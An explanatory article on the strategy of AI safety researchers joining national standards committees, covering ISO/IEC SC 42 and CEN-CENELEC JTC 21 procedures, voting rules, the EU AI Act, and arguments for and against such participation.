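# AI safety researchers joining national standards committees as a strategy for frontier risk

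## How national committees shape AI standards

Frontier risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control. Some people who worry about this risk argue that safety researchers should join national standards committees, which send each country's experts, comments and votes to international and European standards bodies. Those bodies' standards can become the accepted way to comply with a law, or the criteria an auditor uses to assess a company.

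A standard is a document that sets rules or guidance for common and repeated use. Its drafters agree on it by consensus, and a recognised body approves it. Consensus means general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points, and it doesn't require unanimity. Under the procedures for all ISO and IEC technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026), a committee's leadership judges whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto.

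Two committees matter most for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the international one, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its European counterpart, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardization, and writes the standards that support the EU's 2024 AI Act.

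The members of SC 42 and JTC 21 are countries, each represented by a national standards body, so individuals cannot join on their own. These bodies include BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany and AFNOR for France, and ISO refers would-be experts to them. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization* lists 43 national members in 34 countries, because some countries have one organisation for CEN and another for CENELEC. Within the national body, a mirror committee follows the work of SC 42 or JTC 21, decides the country's comments and votes, and nominates its experts.

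A researcher who thinks a draft standard on risk management should mention tests for dangerous capabilities can propose a comment to the mirror committee. If the other members agree, the national body submits it as the country's comment. The comment then goes to the working group, the experts who draft the standard. If they accept it, the project leader or editor changes the text. ISO and IEC require their committees to respond to every comment, though the response can be a refusal.

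A comment on an international draft can also influence a European standard, because CEN-CENELEC task JTC 21 with identifying and adopting suitable international standards, including those of SC 42, as well as writing its own.

### Two roles, and the rules that come with them

A member of a mirror committee can help set the national position by reading drafts, proposing comments and debating the country's vote with people from industry, government and civil society. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) require each national body to form a position that takes account of all the interests affected. Each country can send up to three delegates to a European committee meeting, and they must present the national position even if they argued against it at home.

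Under both European and international rules, national bodies also appoint experts to the working groups that draft standards, and these experts serve in a personal capacity, without instructions. But a draft that ignores national positions may fail when the countries vote, so the European rules advise experts to know those positions. In ISO and IEC, only registered experts may take part, except for guests, whom the group's convenor can invite to at most two meetings. Convenors also report inactive experts, whom the central office can remove.

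Experts and delegates accept CEN-CENELEC's *Code of Conduct for delegates, experts and observers*, which commits them to work for the "net benefit of the European community" and not to hinder the development of standards. According to Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a since-updated guide to AI Act standards, this may require experts to set aside the preferences of whoever pays their salary and travel. The same would apply to a safety organisation's employee. Arguing hard for a stricter clause is normal committee work, but joining to stall a standard would breach the code. A breach leads only to a reminder from the chair or convenor and, if the behaviour recurs, a report to the body that appointed the person.

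Participants in SC 42 have to follow both ISO's and IEC's codes of conduct. Under IEC's code (IEC, 2021), they should accept consensus decisions and avoid repeating the same point in a meeting. A researcher with one overriding concern may find the second expectation harder to meet.

Confidentiality rules bar JTC 21's experts from revealing ongoing discussions or the contents of working drafts, as Pouget and colleagues explain. The European code also forbids them to identify other participants when they use information from outside the official minutes. However, the IEC lets participants share committee documents with relevant stakeholders who help to form a national position, provided the documents stay protected. A researcher can therefore take a weak clause to the mirror committee but cannot post it online to warn the public. Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to check who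 changed what.

### The six steps of a European harmonised standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI adopts at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Pouget and colleagues divide the process of making one into six steps, and CEN-CENELEC provide the time limits.

1. Request. The Commission drafts a request that names the parts of the law to cover and a delivery date, after consulting the standards bodies and other stakeholders. The Commission and representatives of the EU governments approve it. CEN and CENELEC then accept or refuse through their Technical Boards, where each national body has one delegate. The Commission adopted the AI Act request in May 2023, with a deadline that JTC 21 missed. An individual expert has almost no say at this point.

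2. Drafting. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the text, without pay from CEN or CENELEC. The committee's chair sends a draft onward once there is consensus. If consensus proves impossible, a majority of the national members can decide. This is where one person has the most say, because the experts in the group choose the words.

3. Enquiry. The national bodies get 12 weeks to comment and vote on a complete draft, and they can obtain four more. Mirror committee members shape those comments. The working group then sorts through them, including pairs that ask for opposite changes, and JTC 21 remains responsible for the outcome. Sometimes the experts resolve a quarrel by deleting the disputed material. After a negative vote the committee can still revise the text and move on, or hold a second enquiry, but never a third.

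4. Formal vote. The national bodies have eight weeks to accept or reject the final text. They cannot attach conditions, and they must justify a no. An expert can do little by now except try to persuade a mirror committee, because CEN and CENELEC hold over any technical comments until the standard's next review. If the enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes, it may skip this step.

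5. Publication. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Their members adopt it as a national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

6. Assessment and citation. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. In some fields the Commission hires consultants to judge suitability, but for the AI Act it does the job itself, and it gives preliminary assessments while drafting is still going on. The experts can respond to those, but the final decision belongs to the Commission alone.

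### How many countries it takes to block a draft

Each country has one vote in SC 42. Countries that have committed to participate actively are called P-members, but every national body may vote on enquiry drafts and final drafts. Under ISO/IEC rules, a draft is approved at either stage if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments are not counted.

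Suppose 40 countries, all P-members, vote on a final draft, and 11 vote no with technical comments. The 29 votes in favour make 72.5%, which is over the required two-thirds, but the draft fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against it. It would have passed if one of the 11 had voted yes, since exactly a quarter would then have been against. It would also have passed if two of the 11 had submitted no technical comments, because their votes would not have counted, leaving 9 noes out of 38.

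European voting gives large countries more weight. A joint committee such as JTC 21 assigns each project to CEN or CENELEC, whose voting rules then apply. Under the January 2026 rules of CEN-CENELEC, a CEN standard needs at least 55% of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A CENELEC standard needs a simple majority of votes and at least 71% of the weighted votes, with weights from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany. Abstentions are again not counted.

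When the European Commission has requested a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes on it twice, once for all members and once for only those in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, though Liechtenstein has no vote in the tables). They introduced this for decisions launched from 10 July 2023, to apply a new EU regulation (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). CEN's *Voting policy* applies it to the approval of a new project, the enquiry and the formal vote.

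Under CEN's rules, a requested AI standard would fail the population test if Germany, France and Belgium voted no, even if the other 31 countries voted yes. In the European Economic Area count, 26 of 29 countries would be in favour, almost 90%. But the three objectors have 163.9 million of the area's 456.2 million people, or 35.9%, so the countries in favour would represent only 64.1%.

Because the draft still passes the count of all members, the two results conflict and the matter goes to CEN's Technical Board. If the board finds no consensus, the European Economic Area members decide by another weighted vote, in which the three can block the draft again if no member has changed its position.

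Small changes reverse the result. Germany and France alone have 33.3% of the area's population, which is too little to block the draft. But if Poland abstains, its population is no longer counted in the total, the German and French share rises to 36.2%, and their two votes against are enough for the draft to fail. Under CENELEC's weights, the original three votes against make up only 70 of 333, and the draft passes.

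The United Kingdom and Türkiye, which are outside the European Economic Area (EEA), cannot block a standard that passes the count of EEA members. If they and France vote no, for example, the draft fails the all-member count, with 64.5% of the population in favour, but it easily passes the EEA count and is adopted. The United Kingdom and Türkiye would not have to implement the standard. British experts can still draft in the working groups, and for a requested standard that probably matters more than BSI's vote.

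Votes belong to countries, so a researcher has to persuade a national mirror committee before even one vote changes, and building a bloc requires allies abroad. A vote also can't add a sentence to a standard, because CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance allows members only to approve, disapprove or abstain when voting. The enquiry is the useful moment, because a country can send a specific comment and the working group knows that rejecting it may lose a vote later.

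### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard gains its legal force when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. If a company shows that its product meets the cited standard, market surveillance authorities and courts presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard stays voluntary, but a company that interprets the law for itself has to make its case without the presumption. A published standard that the Commission has not cited gives no presumption, and neither does an SC 42 standard on its own. The first standardisation request under the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, meaning AI in settings such as medical devices or education, whereas a separate Code of Practice covers the duties of general-purpose model providers. A researcher concerned with frontier models therefore cannot assume that a seat on JTC 21 brings direct influence over the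 rules for those models.

### Process standards and outcome standards

An outcome standard sets a measurable result or limit that a product must meet. A simple example from food safety is a limit on lead content in parts per million. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, give a more detailed example, the European Commission's specifications for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. These specify the number of experiments, who should administer the test, which metrics to record and the thresholds for acceptance. A process standard sets out what an organisation must do, decide and document, but not the result it must achieve. For example, the AI risk management standard ISO/IEC 23894 requires an organisation to document the consequences of risks and determine its own criteria for acceptable risk, but Pouget and Zuhdi found no meaningful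 guidance in it on how to do so.

Pouget and colleagues attribute the preference for process-based AI standards to the technology itself. Engineers can break conventional software into components and check that each one behaves as intended. They can't do this with most machine learning systems, so they rely on tests, which don't reliably predict behaviour in new situations. Pouget and colleagues add that the systems covered by the AI Act are too varied and too new for experts to agree on numerical limits like those for food. They expect that applying the standards will require expert judgement.

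Experts can still contribute much to a process standard. For example, Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable". A process standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, who should be on the team that decides, how to estimate the risk, and which hazards the team must consider.

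## The case for joining

Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, argued in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that AI researchers should join standards committees because competition may erode safety and standards could counteract that. In his account, countries that want an AI industry may offer incentives without matching oversight, and developers who fear losing a race may take too few precautions. He was concerned about harms ranging from biased systems to "existential threats to human life".

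Cihon conceded that races to the bottom in regulation seldom happen because policy and corporate investment move slowly. He thought the stakes in AI made such inertia less likely. That's a plausible guess, but he gave no evidence for it.

He favoured standards bodies partly because they already exist. ISO and IEC have procedures for getting rival experts to agree, and governments and companies have ways to make others follow the resulting standards. He allowed that a specialised treaty organisation might suit AI well, but outsiders tend to get further when they work with states and seek changes that existing institutions can accommodate.

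### What standards could do about a race

A standard can spread good practice to organisations that would not have worked it out for themselves. Cihon's best example is ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's environmental impact. By 2017 companies in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates, although certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility. So firms will sometimes pay a good deal to meet a voluntary standard. But these figures don't measure how much pollution the standard prevented, and Cihon wrote that ISO 14001 has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems. He expected AI standards to be a partial solution too.

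He also thought that standards could build trust between countries and between developers. Rivals who cannot yet agree on limits can often agree on definitions and measurements, and build on those. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol, which countries adopted and enforced worldwide. A developer that publicly commits to a safety standard also tells its competitors something about its practices without publishing its models. In its summary of the report, the Future of Humanity Institute called this "partial openness" and hoped that labs would use it to share threats and mitigation strategies.

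One worry is that standards also make AI cheaper to deploy across borders, which attracts investment and could speed up the AI race. Cihon argued that standards work will make AI development more efficient whether or not safety researchers take part, so they may as well join and add safety content. This is a good reply to people who want to boycott the committees, but it is less persuasive to those who have other useful work to do.

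Cihon's distinction between two kinds of standards helps explain why the market wouldn't produce the safety content by itself. Everyone gains from following the first kind, such as Wi-Fi protocols, while each company would rather see its competitors follow the second kind, such as pollution limits. Wi-Fi needs a committee to choose the protocol, but nobody has to enforce it afterwards. A pollution limit is closer to a prisoner's dilemma because each company saves money by ignoring it, whatever the others do, so someone outside has to reward compliance or punish violations.

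Much AI safety work resembles the pollution limit, and the incentives weaken the further the work is from a sale. A hospital can demand a certificate for the diagnostic software it buys, but a lab's training experiments have no customer to demand one. Cihon therefore judged that a standard for safety in basic research was "unlikely to develop without concerted effort from the AI community". The rest of his case depends heavily on this point because it explains why volunteers are needed.

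Cihon listed several existing ways to enforce standards. Under World Trade Organization rules, member states that regulate a product must use international standards where suitable ones exist. Governments cite standards in regulations and purchasing contracts, and large companies impose them on suppliers. Following a standard can also lower insurance premiums and give some protection in lawsuits. Cihon acknowledged that countries have resolved few disputes under the trade rules and that the rules don't cover fundamental research, so enforcement was weakest for the work that worried him most.

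### Who was in the room

When Cihon wrote, the leading AI developers were mostly missing from the committees. Among the organisations he considered, only Google and Microsoft took part in the US committee that mirrors SC 42, and none took part in the British one. He also reported that few people from leading organisations volunteered in the AI working groups of IEEE, the engineers' association that produced the Wi-Fi standard. But he based that on observing one group and interviewing the chair of another.

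AI developers now take part in standards work, so the case for joining can no longer rest on their absence. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Microsoft and Google were deeply involved in European AI standards, while independent experts and civil society had "little to no say". The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its emphasis is unsurprising. But Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*, a summary of a conference session on AI standards, also lists standards staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the speakers. A better argument for joining is that developers have people to follow the drafts for them, while the public, which bears much of the frontier risk, has few.

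Cihon thought one researcher could have unusual influence in a standards body. These bodies generally require technical reasons for any change to a text, which favours experts. A scientist who testifies to a legislature or sits on a United Nations expert group only gives advice, whereas a standards expert helps write a document that governments may later enforce. She can also keep her research job, which she might have to give up to work at a regulator. Cihon concluded that standards bodies are "an efficient venue for engagement" for a researcher who wants the most regulatory influence worldwide.

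He added that technical reasoning doesn't remove the politics, since experts can defend several versions of a standard on technical grounds and each version favours somebody. His example of successful influence is Microsoft, which placed its experts on several national committees when it wanted ISO to adopt its Open XML document format. The case shows that a determined participant can influence the process through national bodies, although this participant was a multinational with a single goal and staff in several countries.

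### What Cihon asked researchers to do

In the forum post that introduced the report, Cihon granted that standards have a reputation for being dull and asked people in the effective altruism community to get involved anyway. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.) The report itself addressed researchers, labs and membership organisations, with these requests:

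- Join the national committee that mirrors SC 42, and use it to seek appointment to SC 42's working groups. Cihon thought the group on trustworthiness, which was writing a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, was probably the most valuable place to be in 2019.
- Learn how the process works. AI organisations already had the expertise and the money, in his view, but they lacked timely news of committee business and the institutional knowledge to act on it.
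- Help to draft IEEE's standards on transparency and on systems that fail safely.
- Persuade international associations such as the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by leading AI companies, to become liaisons to SC 42. Liaisons have no vote on final standards but can propose new ones, comment on drafts and nominate experts.
- Develop standards outside the committees and transfer them later, as Adobe did with the PDF format.
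- Work out what safety standards ought to contain, and which companies or countries might adopt them first.
- Use standards to change the culture of AI research, for instance by building a safety checklist into the software that researchers use to train models.

One of the two standards Cihon proposed would begin as a checklist. Before starting a project, researchers would write down exactly what the system is meant to do, what they have done to make it robust, and how they will check its behaviour. Later versions would define levels of risk, set out best practices for each level, and have independent bodies certify the labs. He suggested that certifiers might also monitor large-scale use of computing hardware in real time. Developers have since written something similar for themselves in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and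 what they do when they find them.

The other standard would provide a common way to measure what AI systems can do. Companies could then match their precautions to a system's capabilities, and governments could use the same measurements in international agreements. ISO had already done comparable work for the Paris climate agreement with standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions. Cihon warned, though, that basic research on how to measure capabilities has to come first. Researchers who join a committee before the science is ready may have little to put in the draft, but if they wait, others may have already settled the text.

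He also recommended joining early because he expected AI standards to become more political, as standards for 5G mobile networks had through rivalry between the United States and China. In 2019 SC 42's projects were few and preliminary. The committee has since published standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, so newcomers today will more often revise a text or add to a series than start one.

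### The cost of a researcher's time

A few years later, the forum post *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* renewed the call. TAI is transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The post argued that standardising safety processes spreads good practice and lays the groundwork for regulation. It listed practices that might be worth standardising and recommended that people with AI safety expertise contribute to existing standards bodies.

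The post also discussed the drawbacks more carefully than most advocacy does. A footnote warned against taking the opportunity cost of researchers' time lightly. Few people can do good technical safety research, and committee work would take up their time with procedure as well as substance. The post also listed other drawbacks, including the lack of transparency at many standards bodies and the hundreds of dollars that readers often have to pay for a single standard.

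Cihon replied that leading labs could reduce the burden by assigning staff to follow the standards bodies. Those staff could bring a researcher to one meeting or circulate a draft submission for comments. In the same reply, he doubted that standards could easily influence the most advanced developers. His division of labour makes sense for a large company, and a safety organisation could copy it on a smaller scale. But somebody still has to stay with the draft, because under the two-meeting limit for guests, a visiting specialist can explain a problem but won't be there when the group rewrites the clause.

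Another reader objected more harshly that standards could distract or slow down careful developers, who will need to go beyond any standard to build transformative AI safely, while a reckless developer ignores the rules and wins. Supporters replied that they didn't expect a committee to solve the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend). They hoped for more modest gains, such as steering research towards methods that reduce long-term risk, restricting what AI agents can do on the internet, and giving countries a shared basis for monitoring one another. Much of this disagreement is about whether a reckless developer can ignore the standard, which depends on the law.

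### The European version of the argument

The EU's AI Act gave advocates of joining a law to cite. Two Effective Altruism Forum posts, *Main paths to impact in EU AI Policy* (December 2022) and *Opportunities for impact beyond the EU AI Act* (autumn 2023), adapted the case to it. The later post also advertised a fellowship in EU technology policy, which is a reason to trust its optimism slightly less. The posts' combined argument has six steps.

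1. The law states goals and leaves out the methods. This is a fact. As Pouget and colleagues explain, the AI Act requires certain safety outcomes and tells companies to use the generally acknowledged state of the art, but it doesn't describe the technical methods.

2. Standards fill in the detail. This is a fact for high-risk systems, the subject of the Commission's first request, and an assumption for frontier models. *Main paths to impact* repeats an academic description of the standards as the "real rulemaking" behind the Act. The phrase is a little too strong, because companies don't have to use them. The Commission may request standards for other parts of the Act later, but an advocate can't count on it.

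3. Outside experts can take part through the national standards bodies. This is a fact, and the most practical part of the argument. *Main paths to impact* suggests that newcomers concentrate on risk management, documentation, and the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where good drafting could keep the standards from becoming "a tick-box exercise".

4. Few of the people drafting the standards understand frontier risk. This is an assumption, and a difficult one to check, because JTC 21 does not publish the names of its members and experts, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2023) pointed out. Euronews (2025) reported that civil society made up only 9% of the people on the committee. But an affiliation is a poor guide to expertise. A consumer advocate may know nothing about dangerous capabilities, and a developer's employee may know a great deal.

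5. One more expert on frontier risk could therefore matter a great deal. This is an assumption too. *Opportunities for impact* predicts that technically trained people who understand advanced AI "could make significant contributions". They would have plenty of company: according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, JTC 21's plenary in May 2025 drew over 300 experts, who came from 24 countries, and the national mirror committees contributed upwards of 1,000 more specialists. If influence were spread evenly, one newcomer would have less than a third of one percent of the experts' share. The argument needs influence to be very uneven, with a few active people writing most of the words on any given subject.

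6. Better European standards make frontier AI safer. *Main paths to impact* openly breaks this into assumptions of its own. Private labs must be building advanced AI that they intend to sell in Europe. The Act must affect how they develop it, and not only how they package the European product. And its requirements must either slow development down, which buys time for safety research and better laws, or directly improve the way companies manage risk.

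For the last step, advocates rely on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to maintain than two. *Opportunities for impact* notes that a developer could instead withdraw its model from Europe or make a separate European version, and in either case users elsewhere would not benefit.

The argument's greatest weakness may be its assumption that scarce expertise brings influence. Even if almost nobody on JTC 21 understands how a model could help someone build a weapon, a specialist in that subject would have little to contribute to a draft on the accuracy of software that screens job applicants. General requirements for risk management offer the best chance to use such expertise, since a list of hazards that providers must consider could include some that matter for frontier models.

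The guide by Pouget and colleagues supports a less ambitious version of the case. Many respondents to the Commission's consultations wanted more independent academics and other non-industry experts, partly so that the committee would have enough skilled people to finish its work in reasonable time. A safety researcher who is a good technical writer could be welcome for that reason, whatever the committee thinks of frontier risk.

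### Can experts protect the public by declining to agree?

Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab, who later helped update that guide, made a different argument while he was a member of JTC 21. He was answering a common doubt about how experts could write an AI safety standard when nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough.

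Holtman answered that the experts don't have to agree on a method. If a standard sets a required level of safety and they can't find any evidence-based way to verify that a certain kind of system reaches it, the finished standard will contain "no route by which system X can comply". A provider legally required to comply could then never put that system on the EU market or let it interact over the internet with people in the EU. Disagreement therefore favours caution, because a provider can't comply without an accepted method of verification. Holtman thought the worst cases would be the easiest, since technical experts would soon agree that nobody could verify the safety of a system using technology known to make it wildly unpredictable.

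If he is right, the usual complaint about consensus is much weaker, because safety researchers would only need to sit on the committee and withhold their agreement, without having to win the argument about how to test a frontier model.

Holtman's argument, however, assumes that providers must comply with the standard, and harmonised standards are voluntary, as the guide he later worked on confirms. Holtman acknowledged this in an aside, adding that the alternatives would not let a company evade all expert scrutiny. But a provider that cannot meet the standard loses only the presumption of conformity and can still bring its system to market. That loss may be a serious handicap if the authorities know that the experts looked for a method and found none, but it is not a ban.

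The other difficulty is that working groups sometimes drop disputed material. According to the same guide, the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission requested. For example, a draft might require providers to show that a medical AI system will seldom give dangerous advice in unfamiliar situations, but experts might disagree about whether the available tests prove this. If the group keeps the requirement without naming an acceptable test, it creates Holtman's bar. If it deletes the requirement, it leaves a gap in the standard. The group could also compromise by requiring providers to document how they judged the risk, but then almost any provider could comply.

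A gap in a standard is better than a bad clause in one respect. A standard gives no presumption of conformity with legal requirements it doesn't cover, so the provider must still satisfy the Act. But the provider has no guidance on how to do that, and the regulator has no agreed test to apply. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, expected enough such gaps to propose a separate benchmarking institute for questions that JTC 21 "avoids or answers inadequately".

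Holtman's argument is therefore strongest for a standard that already sets a firm safety level and requires proof that the system meets it. Process standards usually set no such level. Even where one exists, a lone researcher can't veto its removal. She would have to persuade enough colleagues to keep it when deleting it would make the draft easier to finish.

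## The case for working through other bodies

Even people who value standards doubt that formal committees are the right place to deal with the newest AI systems. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and concluded that bodies such as ISO and IEC should leave the most advanced technical questions to other organisations. Much of what the interviewees described is relevant to whether safety researchers should join committees, though the study didn't address that question.

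### Fifty interviews about fairness

The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares topics but can follow up on the answers. Roberts and Ziosi looked for people who differed from one another as much as possible, because committee members have a stake in the answer. One interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". Roberts and Ziosi spoke to members of standards bodies, people at competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who would have to use the standards.

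The study relied on interviews because standards bodies publish little about who proposes and drafts their standards, and there is no public data on who adopts them. Interviews are good for finding out which problems insiders see, but they can't show how common each opinion is, and some of the study's most quotable details come from a single person. ISO paid for the research through a grant, though the conclusions would narrow ISO's role in AI.

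Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness in large language models as their case study. Researchers and regulators had worked on bias in AI for years, so the subject was fairly mature, but language models had made it difficult again. An auditor can check a program that accepts or rejects job applicants by counting how each group fares, but a language model produces text for many different purposes, so there is no single set of outcomes to count.

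Most interviewees thought that international standards could do something for fairness, and they respected the standards bodies' procedures. But they described four problems.

Few companies used the AI standards that already existed. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, was an exception, and Anthropic is certified to it. Interviewees blamed low adoption partly on an excess of documents, since consortia and government institutes publish similar guidance, often faster and in closer contact with developers. Certification might encourage adoption, but a language model's certificate can lose its value soon after issue because the developer keeps changing the model.

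Another difficulty was that fairness involves values. One interviewee said that standards committees tend to settle what counts as a proper procedure and leave the ethical question alone. Countries also disagree about what is fair. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. One participant said that deploying a standard based on that rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom.

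### What newcomers face

The findings on participation matter most to a researcher considering joining. SC 42 had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee said they had never worked in a more diverse standards process. But civil society groups, small companies and countries of the Global South often lacked the time and money to take part properly. One participant estimated that a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies have well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

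Five hours a week for 18 months comes to about 390 hours, or roughly ten full working weeks. The specialist who works 80 hours a week puts in as much time in five weeks. Some interviewees added that large companies place experts on several national committees at once, as Microsoft did for Open XML, and so influence several countries' votes. A small safety organisation with staff in one country can't do the same.

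Interviewees described several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, as largely absent from the committees. These companies had no tradition of standards work and little commercial need for it, since their models don't have to work together as internet equipment does. They preferred consortia and other faster bodies. This may be out of date, as OpenAI now has standards staff, but it suggests that a researcher who wants to argue with frontier developers might find more of them in a consortium than on a mirror committee.

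The remaining problem was that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. There are quicker routes, including one in which an outside organisation submits its own specification for approval, but Roberts and Ziosi judged them still too slow for AI and more open to corporate capture, because the text gets less scrutiny. Work on ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems, began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and had only reached the final-draft stage by 2026, according to ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post by a standards practitioner.

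Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed standards work, because many couldn't attend regularly and newcomers reopened questions the group had nearly settled. Sending more safety researchers could therefore delay the clauses they support if they attend only occasionally.

Roberts and Ziosi suggested modest remedies, such as small but continuing grants, better training, and citation-like credit for academics. They also pointed to the "zero drafts" of NIST, the US standards agency, which let a wide range of people comment on a preliminary text before the formal process starts. Some civil society interviewees doubted that anything short of full participation would give them real influence.

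### Settled questions and open ones

Roberts and Ziosi distinguish "trailing-edge" problems, which are well established, from "leading-edge" ones, where the technology and the methods are still changing. They want formal standards bodies to handle the trailing edge, mainly through process and management standards that stay useful as models change. They want industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, to write the detailed specifications for the leading edge.

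A manufacturer can build a shipping container from one document that gives the dimensions and performance requirements. AI also needs a separate specification. A standard might require a developer to evaluate a model before release, while the specification sets out which test to run and how to score it. The specification's owners could then replace an outdated test without waiting for dozens of countries to vote.

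Roberts and Ziosi also considered whether newer organisations should replace the formal bodies. That happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded and ISO largely failed. But companies wanted common internet protocols, as they did Wi-Fi, whereas safety rules need outside pressure, which the formal bodies can supply through their ties to governments and certifiers. Roberts and Ziosi thought that speeding up the existing bodies could weaken the consensus procedures that earn them trust and would still leave them slower than their rivals.

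The proposal is sensible, but committees are already taking up unsettled questions. In April 2026 Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI (IMDA and EnterpriseSG, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). China has led a proposal for guidance on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, according to a Chinese state television report (王 and 曹, *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, 2026). If SC 42 is going to write about red teaming anyway, a safety researcher has a reason to care about the text even if she agrees with Roberts and Ziosi that somebody else should write it.

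### From fairness to catastrophic risk

Roberts and Ziosi warn that their case study doesn't generalise to every area. Their findings on speed and participation probably generalise best, because the causes are institutional. A draft on testing for cyberattack capabilities goes through the same stages as a draft on bias, with the same paid specialists taking part.

A committee on frontier risk would avoid some of the disputes over values that surround fairness, because hardly anyone defends a model that helps people build weapons. But it would still have to decide how small the chance of a disaster must be before a company may release a useful model, and technical expertise can't answer that.

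Frontier risk looks harder to standardise than fairness, given the state of the science. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed each stage of risk management and found that most AI-specific standards predate frontier models and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Ziosi wrote both papers with different colleagues, so this one is more an extension of the same view to more relevant risks than an independent confirmation of it.

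*Open Problems* also sorts the difficulties into disagreements among experts about the science, clashes between new AI safety practices and established risk management, and failures by organisations to do what everybody already accepts. A committee can't do much about the scientific disagreements, and poor implementation may need a regulator or an auditor. The clashes between practices look like the most promising work for a standards expert.

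Secrecy is another reason the case for specialised bodies is stronger for national security risks than for fairness. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, point out that tests for these risks often involve classified information and could help an attacker if they became widely known. They suggest that institutes share some methods only where their countries already share intelligence. A committee of more than 40 countries that publishes its results is therefore a poor place to work out how to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

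### Raising the minimum

Cihon's doubt about influencing the most advanced developers applies to every standards body. In a comment on the forum post *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, he explained that those developers usually invent the good practices, and standards then raise the minimum by spreading them to everyone else. Using standards to change what the leading developers do would be unusual, though he didn't think it impossible.

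This is a serious problem for a strategy aimed at frontier risk, because new dangers appear first at the companies with the most capable models. A higher minimum is still worth having if less advanced companies soon build models that are just as dangerous, because they would then need the leading companies' precautions too. But the standard has to be ready by the time they catch up.

Cihon suggested that a new standards organisation dedicated to AI safety "could well make sense", with members who worry about alignment. He also proposed a recurring survey in which safety experts would rate the maturity of each candidate practice and say which to standardise first. A specialised organisation would solve the shortage of expertise, but it would at first lack the recognition that lets a European standard confer a presumption of conformity. Perhaps for that reason, Cihon still recommended that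 anyone concerned with the AI Act work in CEN-CENELEC.

### Government institutes as the experts

There is an intermediate view, in which the formal bodies keep their role and governments supply the technical knowledge. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that AI safety institutes suit this job because they employ technical experts, work with one another across borders and can bring together companies and researchers at home. As parts of government, they also have some claim to represent the public. The paper rates three models of cooperation:

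| Model | Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | Ten countries and the EU, which signed a 2024 declaration on AI safety | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China | These two, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
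| Globally inclusive | The countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology, and standards that help systems work together |

These ratings are the paper's judgements, and nobody has tested the first two models as standards bodies. The paper doesn't limit governments to one model. For example, the Seoul signatories could agree on a text quickly and then submit it to SC 42.

Under the globally inclusive model, an institute would advise its country's national standards body and might get one of its staff nominated to a working group. The paper rates SC 42 low on expertise because its members are general standards organisations, which have to consult people at home and may end up relying on industry. This describes the national bodies fairly, but it doesn't show that the experts they appoint to working groups don't know about AI. An institute's advice could help either way, because a mirror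 committee needs someone who can tell it whether a company's technical objection is sound.

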